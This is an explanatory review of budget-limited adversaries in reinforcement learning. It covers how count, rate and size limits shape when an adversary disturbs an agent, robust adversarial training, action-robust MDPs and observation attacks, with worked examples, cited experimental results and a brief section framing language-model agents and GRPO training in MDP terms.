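# Adversaries with a limited budget that learn when to disturb a reinforcement-learning agent

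## What is a budget-limited adversary, and why does timing matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. These agents play video games, control robots and operate software. A small change in what an agent observes, or in how its surroundings respond, may cause an agent that normally performs well to fail.

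Adversarial reinforcement learning studies this weakness by adding a second policy, the adversary, which disturbs the agent and usually earns reward when the agent does badly. A disturbance at a single step is called a perturbation. Researchers nearly always limit the adversary, and some limits restrict how often it may act, so it has to choose when to disturb the agent.

### The agent's task

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

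*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. It has three states: a starting state s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. In the simplest version, action a₁ takes the agent from s₀ to B and action a₂ takes it from s₀ to G. From G or B, either action leads back to s₀. The agent gets a reward of 1 for leaving G and 0 for every other move.

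A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task). Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Here the best policy always picks a₂ in s₀ and collects a reward on every second step, so the value of s₀ is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, the values are about 4.74 for s₀, 5.26 for G and 4.26 for B.

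### The adversary and the game

The adversary is also a policy. In the plainest setup the two sides play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss: if the agent receives rₜ at step t, the adversary receives −rₜ. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train their adversary on exactly this reward. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, write the value of such a game as

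v* = max over π, min over π̄, of E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, āₜ)]

where π and a belong to the agent, and π̄ and ā to the adversary. This is the most the agent can guarantee itself against the worst opponent. Under suitable conditions the order of max and min makes no difference, provided the policies may randomise. A pair of policies that attains the value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone.

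Training the adversary is much easier if the agent is held fixed, because the agent's reactions then become part of the adversary's environment. The adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), classifies the points at which an adversary can interfere.

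- **Observation:** the adversary alters what the agent sees, such as a camera image, and leaves the true state alone.
- **Action:** it changes the agent's choice before the choice takes effect, so that a car steers a few degrees off the angle its driver picked.
- **Dynamics:** it changes how the surroundings respond, for instance by making the other cars speed up.

The survey classifies action perturbations as dynamics perturbations because both change the true state. A false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, but a change to the dynamics affects the rest of the episode whatever the agent decides.

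Suppose the adversary in the three-state example can swap the agent's action for the other one. A swap in s₀ sends the agent to B and reduces its reward on the following step by 1, or by 0.9 after the discount. A swap in G or B doesn't reduce the reward, because both actions lead to the same place.

### Four ways to limit the adversary

We learn little from the success of an adversary with no limit, because we expect it. The limits have no standard names. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, separates a "magnitude constraint" on the size of perturbations from a "volume constraint" on how much data the attacker can touch. The table lists four kinds of limit. In the formulas, δₜ is the perturbation at step t, and bₜ is 1 if the adversary perturbs at that step and 0 if it waits. The last column gives the agent's return in the three-state example, starting from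 s₀ with γ = 0.9, against the most damaging adversary within the limit.

| Limit | Formula | Forces a choice of moment? | Agent's return (4.74 if undisturbed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step | No | 0, if ε is large enough to allow a swap |
| Count budget | Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ | Yes | 3.84 with Γ = 1 |
| Rate budget | policy in effect = (1 − α)π + απ̄ | No | 4.26 with α = 0.1 |
| Cost per perturbation | adversary's reward = −rₜ − c·bₜ | Yes | 0 if c < 0.9; 4.74 if c > 0.9 |

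A size limit caps each perturbation separately. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives each state s a set B(s) of allowed substitutes, typically nearby states, and the adversary can show the agent any of them. Pinto and colleagues cap the force that the adversary can apply to a simulated robot. Both rules let the adversary perturb at every step, so it only has to decide which perturbation to apply.

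Under a rate budget, the timing of attacks is random. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a sudden push, and a size limit to constant pressure. The adversary should have the worst action for the agent ready in every state, because missed turns and turns that come at harmless moments do not carry over.

A count budget carries over from one step to the next, which is why timing matters. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the adversary is a neural network that outputs a score and a target action at each step. It perturbs if the score exceeds 0.5 and it has made fewer than N perturbations in the current episode. Each perturbation leaves one fewer for later, so the right decision depends on the remaining budget as well as the state. Grand-Clément handles this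 by adding the number of perturbations already used to the state. The agent sees that number too, which favors the agent, because in practice it often cannot tell an attack from bad luck.

Some papers penalize each perturbation instead of setting a hard cap on the number. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) let the adversary either attack or do nothing at each step, and subtract from its reward the share of steps it has attacked so far. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) study an adversary that jams the signal between a controller and a machine, and penalize it by a running average of how long it jams. They treat varying the size of this penalty as a way to vary the count budget, since a jammer's energy use is proportional to the number of time steps it blocks.

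A penalty for each perturbation does not always have the same effect as a count budget. In the three-state example, an adversary that incurs a penalty c for each swap faces the same choice at every visit to s₀, if penalties and rewards are discounted at the same rate. It swaps every time if c is below 0.9 and never if c is above 0.9. No value of c makes it swap exactly once, as a count budget of one does.

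*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) uses a hybrid limit, a single budget for the combined size of all perturbations over a window of future steps. Depending on how the formula adds up the sizes, the adversary can spread that total across the window or use most of it in one step. So a limit on size can also require the adversary to choose when to act, if it applies to the sum over time.

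### Why the moment matters

The standard illustration comes from Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player who misses it loses the point. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) add a small perturbation to the image a trained agent sees. At frame 25 of their example, the ball is far from the agent's paddle and the perturbation has no effect on the reward. At frame 84, the ball is about to reach the paddle, and a perturbation flips the agent's move from up to down. The agent then misses the ball.

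Two frames from one game are only an illustration, but the reason they differ is general. One move is about as good as another while the ball is far away, just as both actions are equally good in G and B, but only one move works when the ball is close. An adversary limited to a handful of perturbations wastes them if it uses them on frames like 25.

Finding good steps to perturb is hard because there are so many possible schedules. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ of them, and even a budget of five perturbations in 100 steps allows more than 75 million. The adversary also can't rate each step once and pick the top five, because an early perturbation changes which states come later.

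An adversary may also do better by saving part of its budget. *ACReL: Adversarial Conditional value-at-risk Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game in which the agent must reach a goal without touching lava, while the adversary spends a budget on changing the probabilities of where the agent moves. In two episodes the adversary spends everything at the start. It pushes the agent into the lava in one, but fails in the other and has no influence on the rest of the run. In a third episode it spends heavily early on but keeps a reserve, and for a while it nudges the agent towards the goal. When the agent's route passes close to the lava, the adversary uses the rest of its budget to move the agent right beside it. These episodes were selected, so they show that this behaviour occurs, but not how often it helps the adversary.

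Good timing can also mean striking immediately. Against a standard linear controller that balances a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the learned jammer of Haroon and colleagues struck on the first time step of every episode. A perturbation can also help the adversary without doing visible harm right away. The researchers let the jammer act even when jamming would not make the machine less stable on the next step, because it needs some early jams of this kind to drive the machine out of balance. The part of the adversary that decides whether to perturb now or wait is its timing policy.

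### Attacking an agent and training one

Researchers build adversaries for two purposes and often conflate them. The first is to attack an agent whose policy π is fixed, by finding the perturbations that minimise its return. The second is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an adversary disturbs it, in the hope that it will cope better afterwards. Formally, adversarial training looks for the π that maximises the minimum return over adversaries.

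The limit serves different purposes in attacks and in training. Lin and colleagues limit how often an attacker perturbs frames because perturbing every one makes detection more likely. For a jammer, the limit represents energy. In training, the limit keeps the task learnable. Pinto and colleagues point out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding, while using one with zero strength amounts to ordinary training.

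An attack succeeds if the agent's return falls, while adversarial training succeeds if the agent later does well against adversaries it has not met, or with none present. A successful attack does not guarantee successful training. Schott and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an unchanging adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior and stay vulnerable to others.

This matters for reading the evidence on timing, because limits that force the adversary to choose when to act appear mostly in work on attacks. Lin and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues, and *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks* all keep the agent fixed while the adversary chooses when to disturb it. The best-known training methods, including those of Pinto, Tessler, Zhang and their colleagues, use size limits or rate budgets. *ACReL* is an exception because it trains an agent against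 an adversary with a finite budget.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model reads a task and writes text that can include tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program, search the web or edit a file. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far plus the condition of the files and systems the agent is working on. The action is the next message or tool call, and the reward often comes only at the end, when a checker marks the result. A tool failure is a call that returns an error, a timeout or a wrong or malformed result. It perturbs the observation if the tool did its work and only the reply is false, and the dynamics if the tool never did the work.

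Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train such agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. For example, if four of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the other four fail and score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1. If all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task.

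## How do robust adversarial training and action-robust formulations limit the adversary?

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is the best-known way to train an agent against a learned adversary. Pinto and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for simulated robots, and they limit the adversary by capping the force of its pushes. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues proposed two formulations in which the adversary interferes with the agent's own actions, either by taking over at random steps or by shifting every action a little. In all three formulations the adversary learns how to disturb the agent, but there is no cap on the total number of perturbations.

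### How RARL works

RARL addresses the gap between simulators and the real world. A robot that learned to walk in a simulator may fall on a real floor because the simulator's values for friction or the robot's mass were slightly wrong. Pinto and colleagues treat such errors as extra forces. For instance, higher friction than expected acts like a force opposing the motion at the contact points. An agent that can withstand any such force should also cope with the errors. Since nobody can try every force, a second policy learns which ones make the agent fail.

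At each time step both policies observe the state. The agent picks an action aₜ, the adversary picks a set of forces āₜ, and the simulator works out the next state from both. The ideal agent would attain the max-min value of the zero-sum game defined earlier, with the forces as the adversary's actions. Exact solutions need computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so RARL approximates one by training the two sides in turns:

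1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run a batch of episodes in which both sides act. Update the agent to increase its return, and repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Hold the agent fixed and run new episodes. Update the adversary to reduce the agent's return, again for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2.

The agent and the adversary both learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy. The researchers ran 500 rounds on most tasks and 100 on the easiest.

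Robust adversarial training and action-robust formulations keep retraining the adversary so that the agent doesn't overfit to a fixed one. But each side then faces an environment that changes as the other learns, which *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022) gives as a reason for RARL's instability.

The designers decide where the adversary can push. They wanted to target the robot's weak points, so they didn't give the adversary the same controls as the agent. A simulated adversary can also do things that no robot can, such as changing the friction of the floor. In the experiments, it applies forces to chosen parts of the body. The table shows these parts and the return (mean ± standard deviation) of the best agent from plain TRPO and from RARL when nothing disturbs them.

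| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best plain agent | Best RARL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | center of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (swim with three links) | center of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
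| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The cap on force also determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues began with the aim of doing well in the worst few percent of cases, and a stronger adversary steers training towards worse cases. Very large forces make learning unstable, so *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) sets the maximum force separately for each environment and restricts it in sensitive ones to prevent the agent's policy from collapsing completely.

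### What the RARL experiments found

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task from different random starting points. Even with no disturbance, the average RARL agent did better than the average plain agent on every task except InvertedPendulum, where they tied. The best agents differed less, with RARL's ahead by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2D but behind by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. So on Hopper, RARL's higher average came from fewer bad runs, and its returns varied much less from run to run.

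The researchers next trained a new adversary against each finished agent. The RARL agents lost less, though their training against similar opponents gave them an advantage.

The tests with changed physics are more informative because they involve no adversary. The Hopper agent, for example, trained with a torso mass of 3.53 and was then tested with other masses. The researchers varied the mass on every task except Swimmer, where it made little difference, and varied the friction on the three legged tasks. RARL agents kept more of their return as mass and friction moved away from their training values. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also did better under most combinations of changed mass and friction. Training against an adversary's pushes therefore also helped agents cope with changed physics, as the original argument predicted.

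The comparison was with agents that had trained without any disturbance, so we can't tell from it whether the adversary has to learn or whether random pushes would be enough. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) controls for this by training one agent under a random sideways force, redrawn at every step, and others against learned adversaries.

*RRLS* (2024), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, compares RARL with domain randomization, which has no adversary and instead draws physical parameters such as mass at random during training. Both methods beat an ordinary agent in the worst case. Domain randomization beat RARL on every task except HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, all from the 2017 paper. However, domain randomization requires the designer to list in advance what might vary, which Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid. RARL remains a standard point of comparison, and *RobustRLlib*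 (2026), a software library, implements it with the same bounded forces and alternating updates.

### When and where the learned adversary pushes

Pinto and colleagues also published pictures of the trained adversary acting on two tasks. On InvertedPendulum, when the cart is still and the pole is already leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further in that direction. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel. The pole then falls unless the cart speeds up even more, which may take the cart out of bounds. A push the other way would do less harm because the agent could steady the pole by slowing down.

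On Hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot is in the air. Once the foot touches the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the friction the robot needs to push off.

These are a few selected moments, but they show that the adversary had learned to adjust its push to the state. It had also learned to plan, since a push along the cart's path benefits the adversary only some steps later. Because the cap applies to each step separately, the adversary had no reason to learn to hold back, except when a push would help the agent.

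### Taking over the agent's action, or shifting it

An adversary that applies forces to a robot's body needs access to the simulator. Tessler and colleagues avoid this need by letting the adversary act through the agent's own controls. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) treats this approach and RARL as the same two-player game, except that the adversary can do different things in each. Tessler and colleagues set the adversary's strength with a single number α between 0 and 1, and define two versions of the approach.

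- **Probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP):** this is the rate budget described earlier, under which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α.
- **Noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP):** the executed action is always the blend (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's choice and ā the adversary's. This is a form of size limit.

Suppose an action is a steering angle from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), α is 0.1, the agent wants full right and the adversary wants full left. In the PR-MDP, the car turns fully right on an average of nine steps out of ten and fully left on the rest. In the NR-MDP, the steering angle is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on every step.

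A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which picks one fixed action in each state, but an optimal policy for an NR-MDP may need to randomize its actions.

To see why, let Q(s, a) be the expected return if action a takes effect in state s and both sides then play optimally. The value of a state in the PR-MDP is

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b)

The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, because only one of the two actions takes effect at each step. Neither side gains by hiding its choice from the other. If the agent randomizes, it gets an average of Q-values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the action with the largest Q-value.

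The formula also gives the rate-budget result for the three-state example. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, V(s₀) = 0.9 × 0.9 × V(G) + 0.1 × 0.9 × V(B). Since V(G) = 1 + 0.9 V(s₀) and V(B) = 0.9 V(s₀), we get V(s₀) = 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26.

In the NR-MDP, the executed action combines the agent's and the adversary's choices, so it matters whether the adversary can predict what the agent will do. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state task where actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. The reward therefore grows as the executed action moves away from zero in either direction. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 1 − 2α, and the reward is (1 − 2α)², which is 0.64 when α = 0.1.

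If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the action, so any push helps the agent as often as it hurts. The expected reward is (1 − α)² + α²ā², which the adversary minimizes by choosing ā = 0, and the agent gets (1 − α)² = 0.81.

In a PR-MDP with the same reward, the agent could play 1 every time. The adversary would play 0 whenever it took over, so the expected reward would be 0.9. A coin toss would not change that.

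This difference also affects training. For the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current adversary and switching the adversary to the action with the lowest value in each state. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium. For the NR-MDP, updating the adversary would mean solving a small game in every state, so they use the PR-MDP method as a heuristic, with networks that output one fixed action even though the best policy may be random.

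### Results in continuous control

The experiments use simulated robots trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The robust version adds an adversary network. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper alone, then applied them to other tasks. They used α = 0.1 for both formulations, with ten agent updates per adversary update in the PR-MDP and one in the NR-MDP. On Hopper, the PR-MDP agents did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP results showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could alter them radically.

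On most tasks, both kinds of robust agent did better than plain DDPG, whether random actions replaced some of their own or nothing disturbed them. The researchers discuss one exception, InvertedPendulum, where the PR-MDP agent did worse than plain DDPG. They suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary may have been strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance the pole at all.

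Two further experiments looked for the source of the gains. In one, the agent collected experience undisturbed but still trained on the robust objective. The NR-MDP agent kept most of its improvement, so for NR-MDP the objective itself seems to help, much as regularization does elsewhere in machine learning. The PR-MDP agent needed both the objective and the actual takeovers. Exploration may be part of the reason, because PR-MDP agents beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to make an agent try new actions.

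In the other experiment, the adversary received more updates than the agent. In theory the order of max and min makes no difference in a PR-MDP, but the agents trained this way did worse. The researchers point out that these agents also received fewer updates themselves.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) later got less favorable results in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, where they compared both formulations with TD3, a successor to DDPG. For each task and attack, they reported the higher of the two formulations' scores. The table gives average returns without disturbance and under an attack that shifts every action, within a size limit, in the direction that most reduces the action's estimated value.

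| Task | TD3, undisturbed | TD3, attacked | PR/NR-MDP, undisturbed | PR/NR-MDP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 | 3435 | 705 | 184 |
| Walker2d | 3953 | 1938 | 2616 | 2389 |
| Hopper | 3155 | 1110 | 2865 | 2381 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 | 5984 | 1461 | 1323 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the attack reduces the robust agents' returns by 9% and 17%, compared with 51% and 65% for ordinary TD3, and the robust agents score higher under attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, robust training lowers returns so much that TD3 scores several times higher than the robust agents, even when TD3 is under attack.

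Nie and colleagues were promoting their own method and used a stronger baseline than plain DDPG, so their results don't directly contradict those of 2019. But they show that robust training doesn't reliably improve undisturbed performance. Their method estimates how much reward the agent would lose from the worst allowed shift at each future step, without training a separate adversary. The agent learns from a mix of this estimate and the ordinary one. The resulting agents beat TD3 on all four tasks, with and without the attack. This adversary, too, is limited only in how large a shift it can make at each step.

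### How much experience the probabilistic version needs

Tessler and colleagues proved that their PR-MDP algorithm converges, but it requires a solver that knows the task's rewards and transition probabilities. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies how many episodes an agent needs if it must learn these by trial and error. The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action's value. The agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, but with probability α a simulated adversary replaces that action with the one that has the lowest pessimistic estimate. The gap between the two estimates bounds how much worse the current policy can be than the best one.

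For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm finds a policy within a small margin x of the optimum after roughly

S · A · H³ / x²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate even for ordinary MDPs, which are the special case α = 0. Preparing for random takeovers therefore requires no more experience, to this order, than learning the task itself.

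The general methods for two-player games that Liu and colleagues cite need more samples, by a factor of A or H². In a general game the outcome depends on both players' actions, so if each player has A actions, there are A² pairs to learn about. In a PR-MDP only one action takes effect at each step, so there are only A actions to learn about.

The guarantee covers tasks with a small, finite set of states, and the experiments are also small. In one, the agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 100 per fall. The researchers trained it with α = 0.2, then varied the chance that a random move, or a step down towards the cliff, would replace the move it chose. Overall, it earned much more reward than an agent trained without the adversary. The same was true for an inverted pendulum.

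### Comparing a rate budget with a count budget

The PR-MDP formula for V(s) doesn't track how often the adversary has already acted, because unused turns don't carry over. Tessler and colleagues remark that each player "acts greedily at the immediate step". The adversary still considers the future, because Q includes all later rewards, but it never has to weigh perturbing now against saving the perturbation for later.

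In robust MDPs, an uncertainty set is "rectangular" if the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP has this property. A count budget, which limits how many times a system may deviate from its normal behavior, does not have it. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) introduced such a budget in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, and *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes it as a global constraint that links what happens in different states.

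For example, in a 50-step episode with a rate budget of α = 0.1, the adversary acts 50 × 0.1 = 5 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1. An adversary with a count budget of 5 disturbs the agent about equally often, but suppose that only one or a few steps are decisive.

| | Rate budget, α = 0.1 | Count budget of 5, decisive steps recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at a single decisive step | 10% | 100% |
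| Acts at one or more of three decisive steps | 27% | 100% |
| Acts at all three | 0.1% | 100% |

An adversary with a rate budget would need α = 0.9, or an average of 45 perturbations per episode, to perturb a given step 90% of the time.

The advantage depends entirely on recognizing the decisive step. An adversary that uses its five perturbations on random steps perturbs any given step 10% of the time, the same as under the rate budget. Imperfect recognition still helps a lot. If the decisive step is number 40, an adversary that always recognizes it, but also has a 10% chance of mistaking each earlier step for it, will have a perturbation left for that step in 65% of episodes.

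An agent can also learn different behavior under the two budgets. For example, it might choose between a short route with a reward of 1 and a long route with a reward of 0.8. A perturbation at the short route's single narrow point reduces its reward to 0, while the adversary can't affect the reward of the long route. Under a rate budget of α = 0.1, the short route yields 0.9 on average, so the best policy takes it. Under a count budget of even one perturbation, the adversary waits for the narrow point and reduces the reward to 0, so the best policy takes the long route. Under a rate budget, the long route is better only if α exceeds 0.2, which means an average of more than ten takeovers in 50 steps.

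Preparing an agent for a count budget helps against random deviations. Mannor and colleagues prove a bound on the number of deviations when each step deviates independently with a known probability. For 50 steps and a probability of 0.1, their formula gives at most 11 deviations with 95% probability, and an exact calculation lowers this to 9. An agent that can handle nine perturbations at the worst possible moments can therefore handle nearly every 50-step run under this rate budget.

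The agent may not need to prepare for that many disturbances. Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days and faces occasional, random rushes in which the maximum number of customers arrives at once. They computed ordering policies for various count budgets, which can be done exactly with backward induction. When the budget was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as the best policy computed from the true probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, earned less.

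## What changes when the adversary corrupts only what the agent observes?

RARL's adversary pushes a robot's body, and the action-robust adversary interferes with its controls, so both can do harm whatever the agent believes. An adversary that only falsifies observations can do harm only by misleading the agent into choosing bad actions. For a fixed agent, the worst such adversary is easy to define and, in small tasks, easy to compute. The agent's problem is harder than before because it no longer knows which state it is in.

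### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues formalized this setting in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds the sets B(s) of allowed substitutes, introduced earlier, to an ordinary MDP. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent draws an action from π(· | ν(s)), as if ν(s) were the truth.
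4. The environment produces the reward and the next state from the true s and the agent's action.

In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose entries all lie within ε of the true values. The theory assumes that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time.

Against a fixed policy π, the adversary again faces an ordinary MDP, in which its action is the choice of substitute. The agent's return Ṽ under the best adversary satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

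Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only in the agent's action probabilities, while the reward and next state depend on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for Ṽ leads to the solution, because each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. A best adversary therefore always exists, and it never needs to randomize.

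### What the agent loses

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP may have no such policy, and that the best policy from a given state may have to be random. Their example is a ring of three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states. The table gives returns with γ = 0.99. The last row is an addition to their example.

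| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃; no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on 10% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The policy that is perfect without an adversary earns nothing under attack. The adversary shows S₂ when the agent is in S₁, and S₁ when the agent is anywhere else, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The policies in the last four rows ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them.

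No policy is best from all three states. To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, the agent must always stay when it sees either of them. To earn anything from S₁, it must sometimes move when it sees S₁. But then the adversary can show S₁ while the agent is in S₂ or S₃, and the return from those states drops below 100. If every episode starts in S₁, the policies can still be ranked, and the best rule that uses only the current observation is to move about 10% of the time.

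An agent with memory can avoid this problem. Actions in the ring are deterministic, so an agent that knows it started in S₁ can work out its position from its own actions. It moves once, stays in S₂ forever and earns 100, whatever the adversary shows it.

When the observation adversary is fixed, the agent generally faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which observations are only evidence about the state. Good policies for a POMDP usually depend on past observations and actions. Under RARL, the agent sees the true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP when the adversary is fixed.

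*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2021) demonstrates the benefit of memory in a small grid with a target and several traps. The adversary can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. This repeatedly drives an otherwise perfect agent into a trap, even though the agent uses an exact table of actions rather than a neural network. A POMDP solver then found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the adversary's effect. However, the solver computed this policy for a known adversary, and a new adversary trained against it might do better.

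### A bound on the damage and a penalty built on it

The harm an observation adversary can do depends on how much it can change the agent's behavior. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and allowed substitutes ŝ. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of actions. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the agent's loss in any state satisfies

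V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

where V is the agent's ordinary value function and R_max the largest absolute reward.

This constant turned out to be slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with 2R_max/(1 − γ)², which raises α from 19,802 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1. They also replace the worst state with an average over the states the agent visits. In the ring, no loss can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.005. The bound is too loose to predict returns, but it gives a quantity to reduce in training.

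The 2020 method, which later papers call SA-Reg, adds a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, it searches B(s) for the substitute that changes the action distribution most, and penalizes the size of that change. A plain gradient search starting at the true state fails because the change is zero there, which is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add noise to the search or compute a provable upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

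Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code mistakenly scaled the noise down. Early in training, the search was therefore close to the plain gradient method it was meant to replace. Later projects built on the same code and inherited the error.

The penalty worked much better than training on attacked observations. In 2020 tests on the Hopper robot, an agent trained with attacks on half its steps had a return of 174 when undisturbed, compared with 3,168 for an ordinarily trained agent. An agent trained with the version of SA-Reg that used provable limits had an undisturbed return of 3,704. Under the strongest attack then available, its return fell to 1,224 and the ordinary agent's fell to 734. In the Atari game Pong, the researchers could certify that no allowed perturbation would change any of the agent's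 actions.

Other ways of making a network less sensitive also tighten the bound. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove that setting some of a policy network's weights to zero can never raise a version of the bound based on the size of the weights. They use the 2020 constant, but their conclusion doesn't depend on its value. Pruning can still reduce the agent's undisturbed performance, because the bound only limits the damage an adversary can do.

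### Adversaries that learn what to show

Most early attacks chose each false observation with a rule for the current step, such as making the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible. Robust Sarsa, a stronger attack from the 2020 paper, first learns how much return the fixed agent can expect after each action. It then looks for an observation that makes the agent take an action with a low expected return.

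In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary itself by reinforcement learning, an attack now known as SA-RL. A neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to fit inside B(s). The network's reward is the negative of the agent's, as in RARL, and it needs no access to the agent's internals. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary agent earned a reward of 7,117 when undisturbed and 489 under the Robust Sarsa attack. SA-RL lowered the reward to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

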